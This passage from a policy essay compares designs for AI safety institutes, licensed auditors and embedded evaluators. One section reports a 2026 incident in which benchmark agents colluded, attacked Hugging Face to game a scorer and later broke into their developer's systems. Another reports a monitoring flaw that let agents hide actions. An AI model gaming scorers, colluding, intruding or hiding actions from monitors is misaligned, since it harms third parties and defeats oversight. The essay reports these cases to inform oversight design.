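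Even the rewards for working with foreign researchers come largely from institutions at home. *The Globalization of Science* (2024) argues that researchers increasingly set the rules of science themselves, and that they collaborate with foreigners because it brings them promotion, tenure, prestige and grants. But universities and funders award the promotions and grants, and most of these bodies are national or answer to a national ministry. If they stopped rewarding foreign co-authorship, there would probably be less of it. *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations* (2026) treats the global network and the national systems as connected layers, and cites evidence that national governance affects which collaborations form.

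Some agencies assemble networks on purpose. *People, Places & Things* (Price, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 23 research programmes of ARPA-E, the American mission agency for energy technology, from the agency's own project reports. Programme directors choose the teams, bring universities together with firms, and decide how to stage the funding. Programmes that overlapped tended to share institutions more than individual researchers. These records cannot prove that the overlaps carried knowledge from one programme to another, but they suggest that organisations provide continuity while individual researchers come and go.

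The falling-out between the United States and China is the obvious test of whether governments can redirect an existing research network. Since about 2018, Western governments have imposed disclosure rules, funding restrictions and visa checks on research with China. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service for academic publishing, reports that China's collaboration with the United States has declined since 2019, while its collaboration with the EU has grown and is on course to exceed that with the United States. In Wagner and Cai's data, the United States lay on about 99% of the shortest paths between China and its partners in 2003 and 87% in 2024, with the decline steepening around 2017.

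Wagner (2026) argues in *The Securitization of Science* that the restrictions did less than governments hoped. China's total output more than doubled, from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and the share with only Chinese addresses rose from 77% to 82%. That means the number with foreign co-authors still grew, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. The share with foreign co-authors fell least in the fields that most worry security officials. It dropped by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, compared with 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and a few others. Wagner concludes that governments made collaboration more difficult but did not redirect it.

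But Wagner's figures cover China's collaboration with the whole world. If a German replaces an American on a project, the figures don't change, even though the American government got what it asked for. Wagner and Cai cite research finding that co-authorship between China and formerly central countries has declined in advanced technologies, computing and engineering. The steep falls in the health fields also provide little contrast, because Wagner attributes them mainly to the growth of China's own research. She also says her data cannot isolate the effect of any policy, or reveal secret work or partnerships that never began.

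The findings are compatible if a government can cut its own researchers off from part of the network but cannot stop others from taking their place. The government would then have real power, but using it would mostly harm itself.

### What a national body can see

Everyone in the network, including a national body, sees only part of the world's research. The policy question is how a country can see more, and the answer seems to involve having good people at home. Wagner and Leydesdorff say that joining international work depends on being an attractive partner. They warn that collaboration lasts only where there is good local science and solid technical skill, and they advise developing countries to raise their own research spending alongside their foreign links.

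Leydesdorff and Zawdie distinguish codified knowledge, which can spread through papers and patents, from tacit knowledge, which stays with the people and places that have it. Anyone can download a foreign paper, but a government needs someone who knows the subject nearly as well as the paper's authors to tell whether it is right and what it leaves out.

China, the most successful newcomer to the international research network, fits poorly with the view that national systems are obsolete. As Leydesdorff and Zawdie note, China built its policies around the idea of a national innovation system after it opened its markets in the early 1990s. Chinese researchers had links with about half of all possible partner countries at the start of Wagner and Cai's series and with about 91% by 2024. Papers by Chinese authors alone went from 15% fewer citations than the world average for their field in 2018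 to about 1% more by 2025. These gains don't prove that the national institutions were responsible, and China's international papers still do much better, at over 1.7 times the world average in the latest reliable figures.

The network also misses some research. Co-authorship data cover published work, most of it academic, but business drives American research and development, which totalled $940 billion in 2023 according to FABBS's *New Report Reviews Changing R&D Landscape* (2025). Much of what companies learn never appears in a journal. Officials with security clearances or a legal right to inspect factories can sometimes see information that even the best-connected professors cannot.

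Researchers may also disguise what they publish. In a small preliminary sample of computer science papers by authors based in China, Wagner found that "facial recognition" disappeared from titles and abstracts after 2018, while worldwide its use fell by about half. Mentions of agriculture rose far faster in these papers than elsewhere. She suspects that researchers were choosing safer words. But mentions of drones in the same papers rose more than sevenfold, so any disguise was inconsistent.

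### A network with nobody in charge

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true without qualification. The network in the co-authorship studies formed without any official deciding who should work on what, whereas in the networked-functions model a government designs the network. We can infer little about how well governments would direct a network from evidence that science does well without much direction.

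Leydesdorff and Scharnhorst describe the global level of the system as "not a steering agent with a positive agenda". They see it as a source of pressure on existing institutions, which may survive but will probably have to change both their form and their function. Leydesdorff and Zawdie give national systems the continuing job of retaining the wealth that comes from globally produced knowledge. Leydesdorff, who co-wrote the original study, therefore expects national institutions to adapt, and somebody in each country still has to decide what they should do and pay for it.

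Co-authorship data don't help much with that decision. Ahrweiler and Keane (2013), in *Innovation Networks*, complain that most network analyses leave out what the participants are trying to do. A map of joint papers shows who worked with whom, but not whether an important task went undone because nobody wanted it. Such tasks will often go undone if researchers choose projects for recognition. Repeating another team's measurements or maintaining a reference standard wins few prizes, which is one reason governments set up standards institutes and pay people to do this work.

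Preferential attachment could even support the case for a single institute. It produces networks with a few dominant hubs, so a government that wants its scientists to be sought-after partners might reasonably put its best people in one well-known institute. Whether this would work better than several good institutes depends on how many good people there are and how much they gain from working in the same place, neither of which the co-authorship studies measure.

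The White House's *A New Golden Age* also argues that institutions and systems "built for the last century" will slow down even the most capable AI models. But it asks the government to mobilise the whole research enterprise around national challenges, which is much closer to the Japan Freeman described than to anything Wagner recommends.

For science in general, the case holds up only as good advice on running national institutions. An institute whose staff rarely work with foreigners will miss much of what happens in its field, so institutes should hire people with ties abroad and let them travel and publish with outsiders. Wagner and Cai are probably right that security rules should target sensitive work instead of people's nationality, since broad rules also cut off contacts that a country needs in order to keep up.

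The stronger claim, that science has outgrown national institutions, looks wrong. Research councils, universities and public laboratories fund much of the network and train many of the people in it. The co-authorship data also give no reason to prefer several national bodies to one. In Freeman's account, a single ministry coordinated Japan's system, while in the United States several agencies divided the work that Bush had wanted one agency to do. Researchers from both countries joined the same global network. The case for dividing an AI safety institute's work therefore has to rest on the functions themselves.

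## The case for spreading the functions over several bodies

Finding security flaws in software, maintaining a measurement standard and assessing a biological hazard require different expertise, and the specialists in each work in existing organisations. Supporters of the networked-functions model would have them do the work there, and would set up a new body only for tasks that nobody can yet do.

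### Form follows function

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report (2023) applied the architectural maxim "form follows function" to AI governance.

The UN AI Advisory Body noted that governments had started several regulatory initiatives, but many communities had no part in them, and a few companies in even fewer countries held most of the data, computing power and talent. It set out five principles for any new institution and seven functions that somebody would have to carry out, including regularly assessing where AI was heading, harmonising safety standards, coordinating the response to emergencies and developing binding norms of accountability. It did not yet decide which institutions should carry out these functions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), called for a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture". The report proposed a scientific panel,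 a policy dialogue and a small office in the UN Secretariat to connect the parts, but did not recommend an international AI agency.

Listing the tasks first is sensible, because nobody can judge a design without knowing what the body is for. But the group leaned towards a network before it matched any function to any body, so the list did not lead it to that form. One of its five principles was already that AI governance should use existing institutions "through a networked approach". The group also had little choice, because the UN cannot order its members to pool their experts in one place, whereas a national government can order its departments to do so. A government that lists the tasks before choosing a form may end up with a single agency, if most of the tasks need the same people and the same secrets.

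### France: four existing bodies

France followed the rule about as literally as a government can. On 31 January 2025 it opened INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. The institute consists of four public bodies that already existed:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
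- PEReN, a team of data scientists who support the regulators of digital platforms

Two more bodies steer them: the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

Spreading the functions over existing bodies lets trained people start at once. LNE (2025) describes more than 15 years of work on measuring AI and more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. A new agency would need years to build a comparable record, although most of those evaluations probably involved systems much simpler than today's frontier models.

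LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027, which has eleven projects. ANSSI leads one of them, SEPIA, on the security of products that use AI, and works on it with Inria, LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and security-testing laboratories. They are cataloguing known attacks and will develop penetration tests for outside auditors to carry out. ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, the state's service against foreign interference online, will build an open-source library for checking how well detectors recognise AI-generated text, images and sound. The DGE holds quarterly meetings to keep everyone up to date on the EU's AI Act. INESIA will also supply testing tools to the 16 or more national regulators who enforce the act.

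INESIA's members could evidently cooperate without an institute. ANSSI led a cyber-risk analysis of AI with Inria, LNE, PEReN and others, and 19 countries co-signed it (ANSSI, 2025). The analysis came out around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, within days of INESIA's opening, so the members must have done most of the work beforehand. It is less clear how much the institute adds.

INESIA could add most on the gravest risks. For offensive hacking and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, outsiders generally have to rely on what developers say, according to LeMagIT. INESIA's members want to provide a counterweight. So far they plan to identify useful research, review ways of reducing the risks and assemble test data, but they have given no public dates for the most important results. None of the four members is a biological or nuclear laboratory. A government that builds a network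 from existing bodies gets their gaps in expertise along with their experience.

France's total spending on these functions is hard to estimate. INESIA has support from France 2030, a government investment programme, and its members keep their own budgets. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI safety and reliability, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), but that figure covers only one member's programme.

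### India and countries without frontier companies

A network of bodies may suit countries where no frontier developer is based. A single agency there would have few companies to deal with and little leverage over foreign ones. A university or standards body could still do useful work on local languages or on AI in hospitals.

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), then director of the think tank Carnegie India, thought India might not need an institute. He described two camps. One thought an Indian institute would give poorer countries a say in global norms and bring in technical skills that the government lacked. The other, made up of officials and people from industry, feared another bureaucracy in a field already crowded with ministries. Much of this scepticism came from the largely mistaken belief that safety institutes make rules.

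Chaudhuri proposed that India stop copying other countries. Its AI safety institute could be a physical place in a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, with links to existing groups. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans. They would get cheap computing power and could adapt open models using data from India and similar countries. The ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

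This would be reasonable to build, but it would hardly be a safety institute. The functions Chaudhuri lists are mostly about access and innovation, and someone who started with testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities would not have designed an incubator. His essay illustrates how much an institute's form depends on who lists its functions.

Other Indian proposals stayed closer to the usual tasks. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, recommended a hub-and-spoke design in which the spokes would represent startups, large companies, universities, civil society and government. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that several participants at a roundtable of more than 20 people also favoured a hub and spokes, with regional centres and experts in fields such as farming and health. The roundtable agreed that the institute should not regulate. One difficulty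 with Sahiba's design is that giving a group a spoke to represent it does not settle what work that spoke will do. Large companies with a spoke would also be helping to run a body that may test their products.

The Indian government announced its institute on 30 January 2025, with a hub-and-spoke structure. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, and the spokes are universities, research institutions and companies that take on projects. The mission's early safety projects covered topics such as bias, machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) and, in a second round, deepfake detection. Indian universities can do this work well, and none of it requires access to an unreleased frontier model.

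### Four other designs

Governments elsewhere have combined existing bodies in other ways.

| Country | Legal form | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A centre in a university | Researchers at the centre and their partners |
| Canada | An office in the innovation ministry | CIFAR and the National Research Council |
| Japan | An office in a public IT agency, under an interministerial council | The office, with public research institutes |
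| China | An association | Member universities, laboratories and state think tanks |

Singapore put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its safety institute two years later. Sahiba notes the centre's emphasis on transparency and on checking where content comes from. Singapore's approach gives the whole job to one existing specialist body, so it has the same weakness as a single agency if that body loses its funding.

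In November 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. A ministry runs the institute, CIFAR (a research charity based in Toronto) funds studies that academics propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government asks for. It makes sense to separate the academic studies from the government projects because, in a single team, an urgent request from a minister will usually take priority over a study that may take three years.

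A council of officials from about ten ministries and agencies oversees Japan's AI safety institute, which has its office in the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In September 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The council keeps every interested ministry informed. It also gives each one a chance to delay the work, but the guides came out within eight months of the institute's founding, so any delay can't have been severe.

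China's design is the loosest. In February 2025 a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. They publish technical work under their own names. In July 2025, for instance, the Shanghai laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The association gives foreigners a point of contact, but it is unclear whether it has any authority over its members.

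### Surviving a closure

A government can weaken a single agency by leaving its top job empty. This happened at the US centre, which had also moved closer to the White House by then, according to the headline of Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l’IA CAISSI sans direction* (2026). When the head of LNE or Inria leaves, the other members of France's INESIA carry on. If a minister abolished INESIA, all four members would keep their staff, laboratories and other legal duties.

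The protection a network gives depends on whether it duplicates functions or only divides them. Suppose any one body has a 10% chance of losing its money or leadership in the next few years. If a single agency fails in this way, every function fails with it. If four bodies each hold one function, and their troubles are independent, the chance that all four fail is only 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

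On average, the government loses a tenth of the work under either arrangement. A network is much less likely to lose everything but more likely to lose something. That is a good trade if the functions are useful separately, but a bad one if every function is needed, as in the imagined biological-weapons test, because losing any one of them stops the whole process. To reduce both risks, a government has to pay for two bodies that can do the same job.

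The bodies in a network are also unlikely to run into trouble independently of one another. All six of INESIA's bodies belong to the French state, and India's spokes take on their projects under one mission, so a hostile government in either country could cut funding for the whole network in a single budget. Members with other funding and duties would survive, but they might well stop working on AI safety.

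### Keeping some tasks apart

Some pairs of tasks go badly when the same people do or fund both. An official who needs companies to keep cooperating has a reason to set an easy pass mark. Someone who approved a model is a poor choice to investigate why it later caused harm.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, based a design on this kind of conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations published it in July 2026, in response to a plan for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Vinh Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi had been NIST's chief AI adviser. With Kat Duffy, they proposed separating three functions from the start, in both structure and money:

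- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing. AI companies should pay for it, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of serving the public should do it. One possible pair is RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights organisation.

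Nguyen and colleagues draw their warning from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, so a strict agency risked losing customers. FINRA tries to control a similar conflict by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues think this falls short because of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. For example, a public governor might start hoping for an industry job, and the board would still have the required majority.

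Separate funding deals with a different part of the problem, the influence that comes from paying staff salaries. Staff work under that influence every day, while the board meets only occasionally. If the people who write the specifications receive no industry money, no company can threaten to withdraw it, whoever sits on the board. Companies could still stop paying for infrastructure, which would slow testing but would not change the criteria for passing.

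Evaluation is the weak point, because Nguyen and colleagues do not say who should pay the evaluators, the closest equivalent to the rating agencies. They also want companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. If some of that money went to the evaluators, the old conflict of interest would return, but in a milder form, because a company can't easily threaten to withhold a fee it has already promised.

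Testing infrastructure also affects what evaluators can find. Under the proposal, frontier companies could lend engineers to build the shared testing tools. If those tools can run only short tasks, evaluators will not learn what a model does when it works alone for a week, whatever the specification requires. An independent body would have to check the tools, and a measurement institute such as NIST or LNE would be well suited to do so.

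The proposal does help with secrecy. A small group with security clearances, within the intelligence community, would help improve the tests but would not write them. Results would come in three tiers: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of what the model can do. If the tiers were agreed beforehand, the company in the imagined test would at least get the confidential findings.

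Nguyen and colleagues also write that no institution, public or private, has done frontier evaluation at scale. That seems harsh on the UK institute, but if it is even roughly true, it undercuts the rule of giving each task to those who already know how to do it. RAND knows about secrets and the Center for Democracy & Technology knows about rights, but they would have to learn much of the testing on the job, as a new agency would. The case for a separate testing body therefore rests almost entirely on keeping testing apart from the other functions.

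### The cost of coordination

The members of a network have to agree on who passes what to whom, and the number of possible links grows faster than the number of members. Each of n bodies can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of links is:

n(n − 1) / 2

If one of the n bodies is a hub and the others deal only with it, the number falls to n − 1.

| Bodies | Links if every pair deals directly | Links through a hub |
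|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 22 | 231 | 21 |

INESIA's four members and two steering bodies make six, and the 16 regulators who will use its tools bring the number to 22.

Real networks rarely have as few links as a hub arrangement. If INESIA's two steering bodies work with each other and with all four members, that makes nine links rather than the hub's five. SEPIA also links ANSSI, Inria and LNE directly, and the work on detectors links ANSSI and PEReN, so at least 13 of the 15 possible links are in use. The members were brought in because each knows something the others don't, and they can't share it properly if everything has to go through the centre.

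A hub also has to relay messages between its spokes. In a network of 22 bodies, including the hub, 210 of the 231 pairs consist of two spokes, and all their messages to each other pass through one office. If that office is slow or has no head, the network has much the same single point of failure as an agency.

Six teams in a single agency also have 15 links between them, but they share a building, a director and a security system, so a link may require only a conversation. Two public bodies may need a legal agreement before one can show the other a company's data. It therefore makes sense to keep together tasks that need daily exchange, such as designing and running a test, and to separate those that need only occasional contact, such as writing standards and investigating incidents.

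The evidence from France on these costs is thin. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the governance of French AI policy remained complex, despite some improvements and several examples of good coordination. That finding covers the whole national strategy, so it is at most a hint about INESIA. In July 2026, French and German officials met to agree on closer work between their evaluators. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* names INESIA and both of its steering bodies among the participants on the French side, and a single institute on the German side.

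### Priorities, gaps and responsibility

Spokes have other work to do. In Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, describes evaluating models as both an urgent task and a lasting priority for public research. But Inria's priorities also include AI for industry, AI that uses fewer resources, and AI as an aid to scientists. If a frontier model came out in the same week as a deadline for one of these, INESIA's steering bodies would have to hope that Inria put the model first. A hub that controls money can instead pay for a spoke's time under a contract with deadlines, and take the work elsewhere if the spoke is late.

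A network can also leave tasks unassigned. Starting from a list gives some protection, because an official can assign each item on it. LeMagIT's account of the French plan, for instance, mentions nobody whose job is to investigate after a model has caused harm, and it would not be difficult to assign someone. Tasks that nobody foresaw are harder to cover. Few people drawing up a list in 2024 would have included finding out why a company's own test agents had attacked another firm. The head of a single agency can assign such a task the same day, while a network needs a standing rule that the hub takes on any task without an owner.

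Critics are most worried that nobody is accountable for the whole system. A French parliamentary committee asking why INESIA had missed something would have to summon two steering bodies, and each could blame the other. A committee questioning Japan's council would have even more people to choose from. Holding one official accountable for everything would be unfair unless that official had some power over the result. At a minimum, the official would need to see every finding, set deadlines, and reassign a task and its funding when a body fails to deliver.

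A hub with those powers would look a lot like an agency that contracts out most of its work. The main remaining difference would be who employs the experts. That would affect pay, secrecy and what happens when a minister loses interest, but it is a much smaller difference than the one between an agency and a loose association such as China's.

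## The case for licensed private evaluators

A hub that contracts out its work could hire private organisations rather than public bodies to test the models, while the state decides which organisations are fit to do so and supervises their work. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version with one industry-funded standards body. Others want the government to license several independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit AI developers or their models.

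### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis's template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join.

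FINRA's board has a public majority, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises the whole organisation. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal to it against FINRA's punishments. The industry pays for its own regulation, but a firm cannot leave FINRA or choose a more lenient regulator.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that a similar body should work as follows:

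1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it is open-weight. Weaker models from start-ups and universities are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary at first.
3. The body tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories join in where national security is at stake.
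4. The body revises its tests, perhaps every quarter. It consults the developers to begin with, but later writes tests they have never seen, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
5. Once the method has proved itself, a model has to pass before its developer can release it in the United States.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before release would still comply. Hassabis also names nobody to decide when the method has proved itself, and without such a person the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies liked. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*

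The plan was popular with the people it would oversee. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes anything like licensing, thought it better than direct regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger system, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release.

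Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind, with the SEC as supervisor. Kahn explains that the SEC, which seems an odd choice for AI, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. Its staff know how brokers work but would find it much harder to tell a good test for biological weapons from a bad one, so they would need help from a technical body such as the US centre.

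### Licensing several auditors

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the US centre would license auditors, and each frontier company would have to hire one. The auditor would examine the company and recommend changes, but Transformer notes that the company would not have to make them.

Two Californian bills from 2025 took other routes. In SB 813, State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed that private bodies designated by the state certify models, and that certification help developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or damage. This would give companies a reason to seek an audit without forcing them to, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient auditor more valuable. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

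*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what private auditors should do. It proposes that they check a company's safety claims and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses unreleased models, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. Each audit would state which of four levels of assurance it gives. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information that the company chooses to supply. At level 2, the auditor receives more confidential information and relies less on the company's word.

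An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A licence can require auditors to be competent and independent, but for now even good auditors have to take some things on trust.

### Pay, speed and talent

The main practical argument for private bodies is money. Hassabis wants substantial industry funding so that the standards body can attract the best technical staff and buy enough computing power for large tests. It would not have to follow federal pay rules or rely on Congress to fund it each year. The latter matters when the US centre has been waiting for a modest budget increase.

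Private bodies can also hire without a minister's approval. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the US centre's new head, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. A private body could have kept either man, though a hostile president could still pressure it through its supervising agency.

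Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. A private body can drop an outdated test without a public consultation, which helps when models improve every few months.

The argument from talent is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues observe that much of the expertise is already in the private sector, but most of it is in the companies that need auditing. The same few organisations repeatedly appear as evaluators. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, did two pieces of work at OpenAI in summer 2026 and signed an agreement for another in November. Competing auditors would have to share a small pool of people, just as separate government offices would.

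### When companies pay their examiners

Before 2008, companies that sold bonds paid the credit-rating agencies and could approach several before hiring the one with the most favourable view. This can lower standards even when every examiner is honest. Suppose three AI auditors each independently have a 60% chance of failing a borderline model. If a regulator assigns one of them, the model has a 40% chance of passing. If the company can consult all three and hire the most favourable, the model fails only when all three would fail it, so its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

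With several licensed auditors, a developer could leave a strict one for a more lenient one, which it could not do with a single compulsory standards body. But a single body can be lenient with the whole industry, and critics say FINRA is lenient with brokerages. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than spend what it takes to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn reports that it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

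Rules can reduce these conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so companies could not shop for favourable terms. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new job, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. No company could then reward a lenient auditor, though the industry could still lobby for a smaller levy.

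### The Hugging Face investigation

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the company for access. The biggest private investigation of 2026 shows how much a willing company can provide and what it can withhold.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood carried out a joint investigation. The two organisations accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

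The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible, so agents began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from a software store that the agents had turned into a message board. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the investigators questioned nine of its researchers.

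*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 joined the attack, apparently to get clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI planned for two days on site. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and sent over a thousand more transcripts. That was generous for a company in the middle of a crisis. But OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the company's safeguards had worked, how it planned to fix the problem, and the agents' later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators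 said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where their report noted it.

They could not establish everything, even within the scope. They could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages or altered logs without leaving a trace, but could not rule it out.

There was also too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A government team would also have struggled with the volume of data, but with a legal right to the records, it could have asked about the training and the later break-in even if OpenAI objected.

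Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by their conclusions. Still, this is much the same conflict that the rating agencies had, except that the evaluator depends on the company for access instead of fees, and refusing the company's money does not remove it.

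Hassabis's pre-release test would not have applied to this model, which was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. To cover such cases, a licensing law would have to give auditors the right to examine models that a company uses only internally, as Brundage and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

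### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a time, ideally with an employee's access. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending one researcher to study the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the system. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

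Evaluators who could only send questions to a finished model would probably have missed the flaw. In September Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore risks losing joint business as well as its audit fee if it annoys Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule Accenture out. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and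 funding. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the clearest, and they improve on the summer's terms in one respect.

| Work at OpenAI in 2026 | Time | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation (METR and Redwood) | Six days on site | Messages, transcripts and nine researchers | A 91-page report, which OpenAI could redact |
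| Study of the monitoring system (METR and Redwood) | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Assessment of whether models secretly work against their developers (Apollo) | Four months | Selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can also explain how redactions limit its conclusions. But it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.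 The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the announcements.

Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit, because it will partly be assessing work it has helped to do. It will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs, correct unwanted behaviour and improve the models' alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. That looks right, since an employee studying the same questions would not normally need approval for each conversation.

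### Findings that are secret

Unlike a FINRA examiner going through a broker's accounts, an AI evaluator might discover how to make a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a private body with early access to every leading model would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Hassabis proposes bringing in federal agencies and national laboratories for tests that touch on national security. Nguyen and colleagues would sort findings into three tiers, to settle in advance who sees the results. Physical precautions also help. In the summer study at OpenAI, company staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on OpenAI's devices and could not take them off the premises.

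These measures can protect what an evaluator learns, but they don't give it access to the government's classified information. An evaluator without clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is common knowledge or a serious breach. Private bodies are therefore better suited to checking whether a company has its AI agents under control than to testing whether its models could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, because checking control depends mostly on the company's own records.

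### The White House accord

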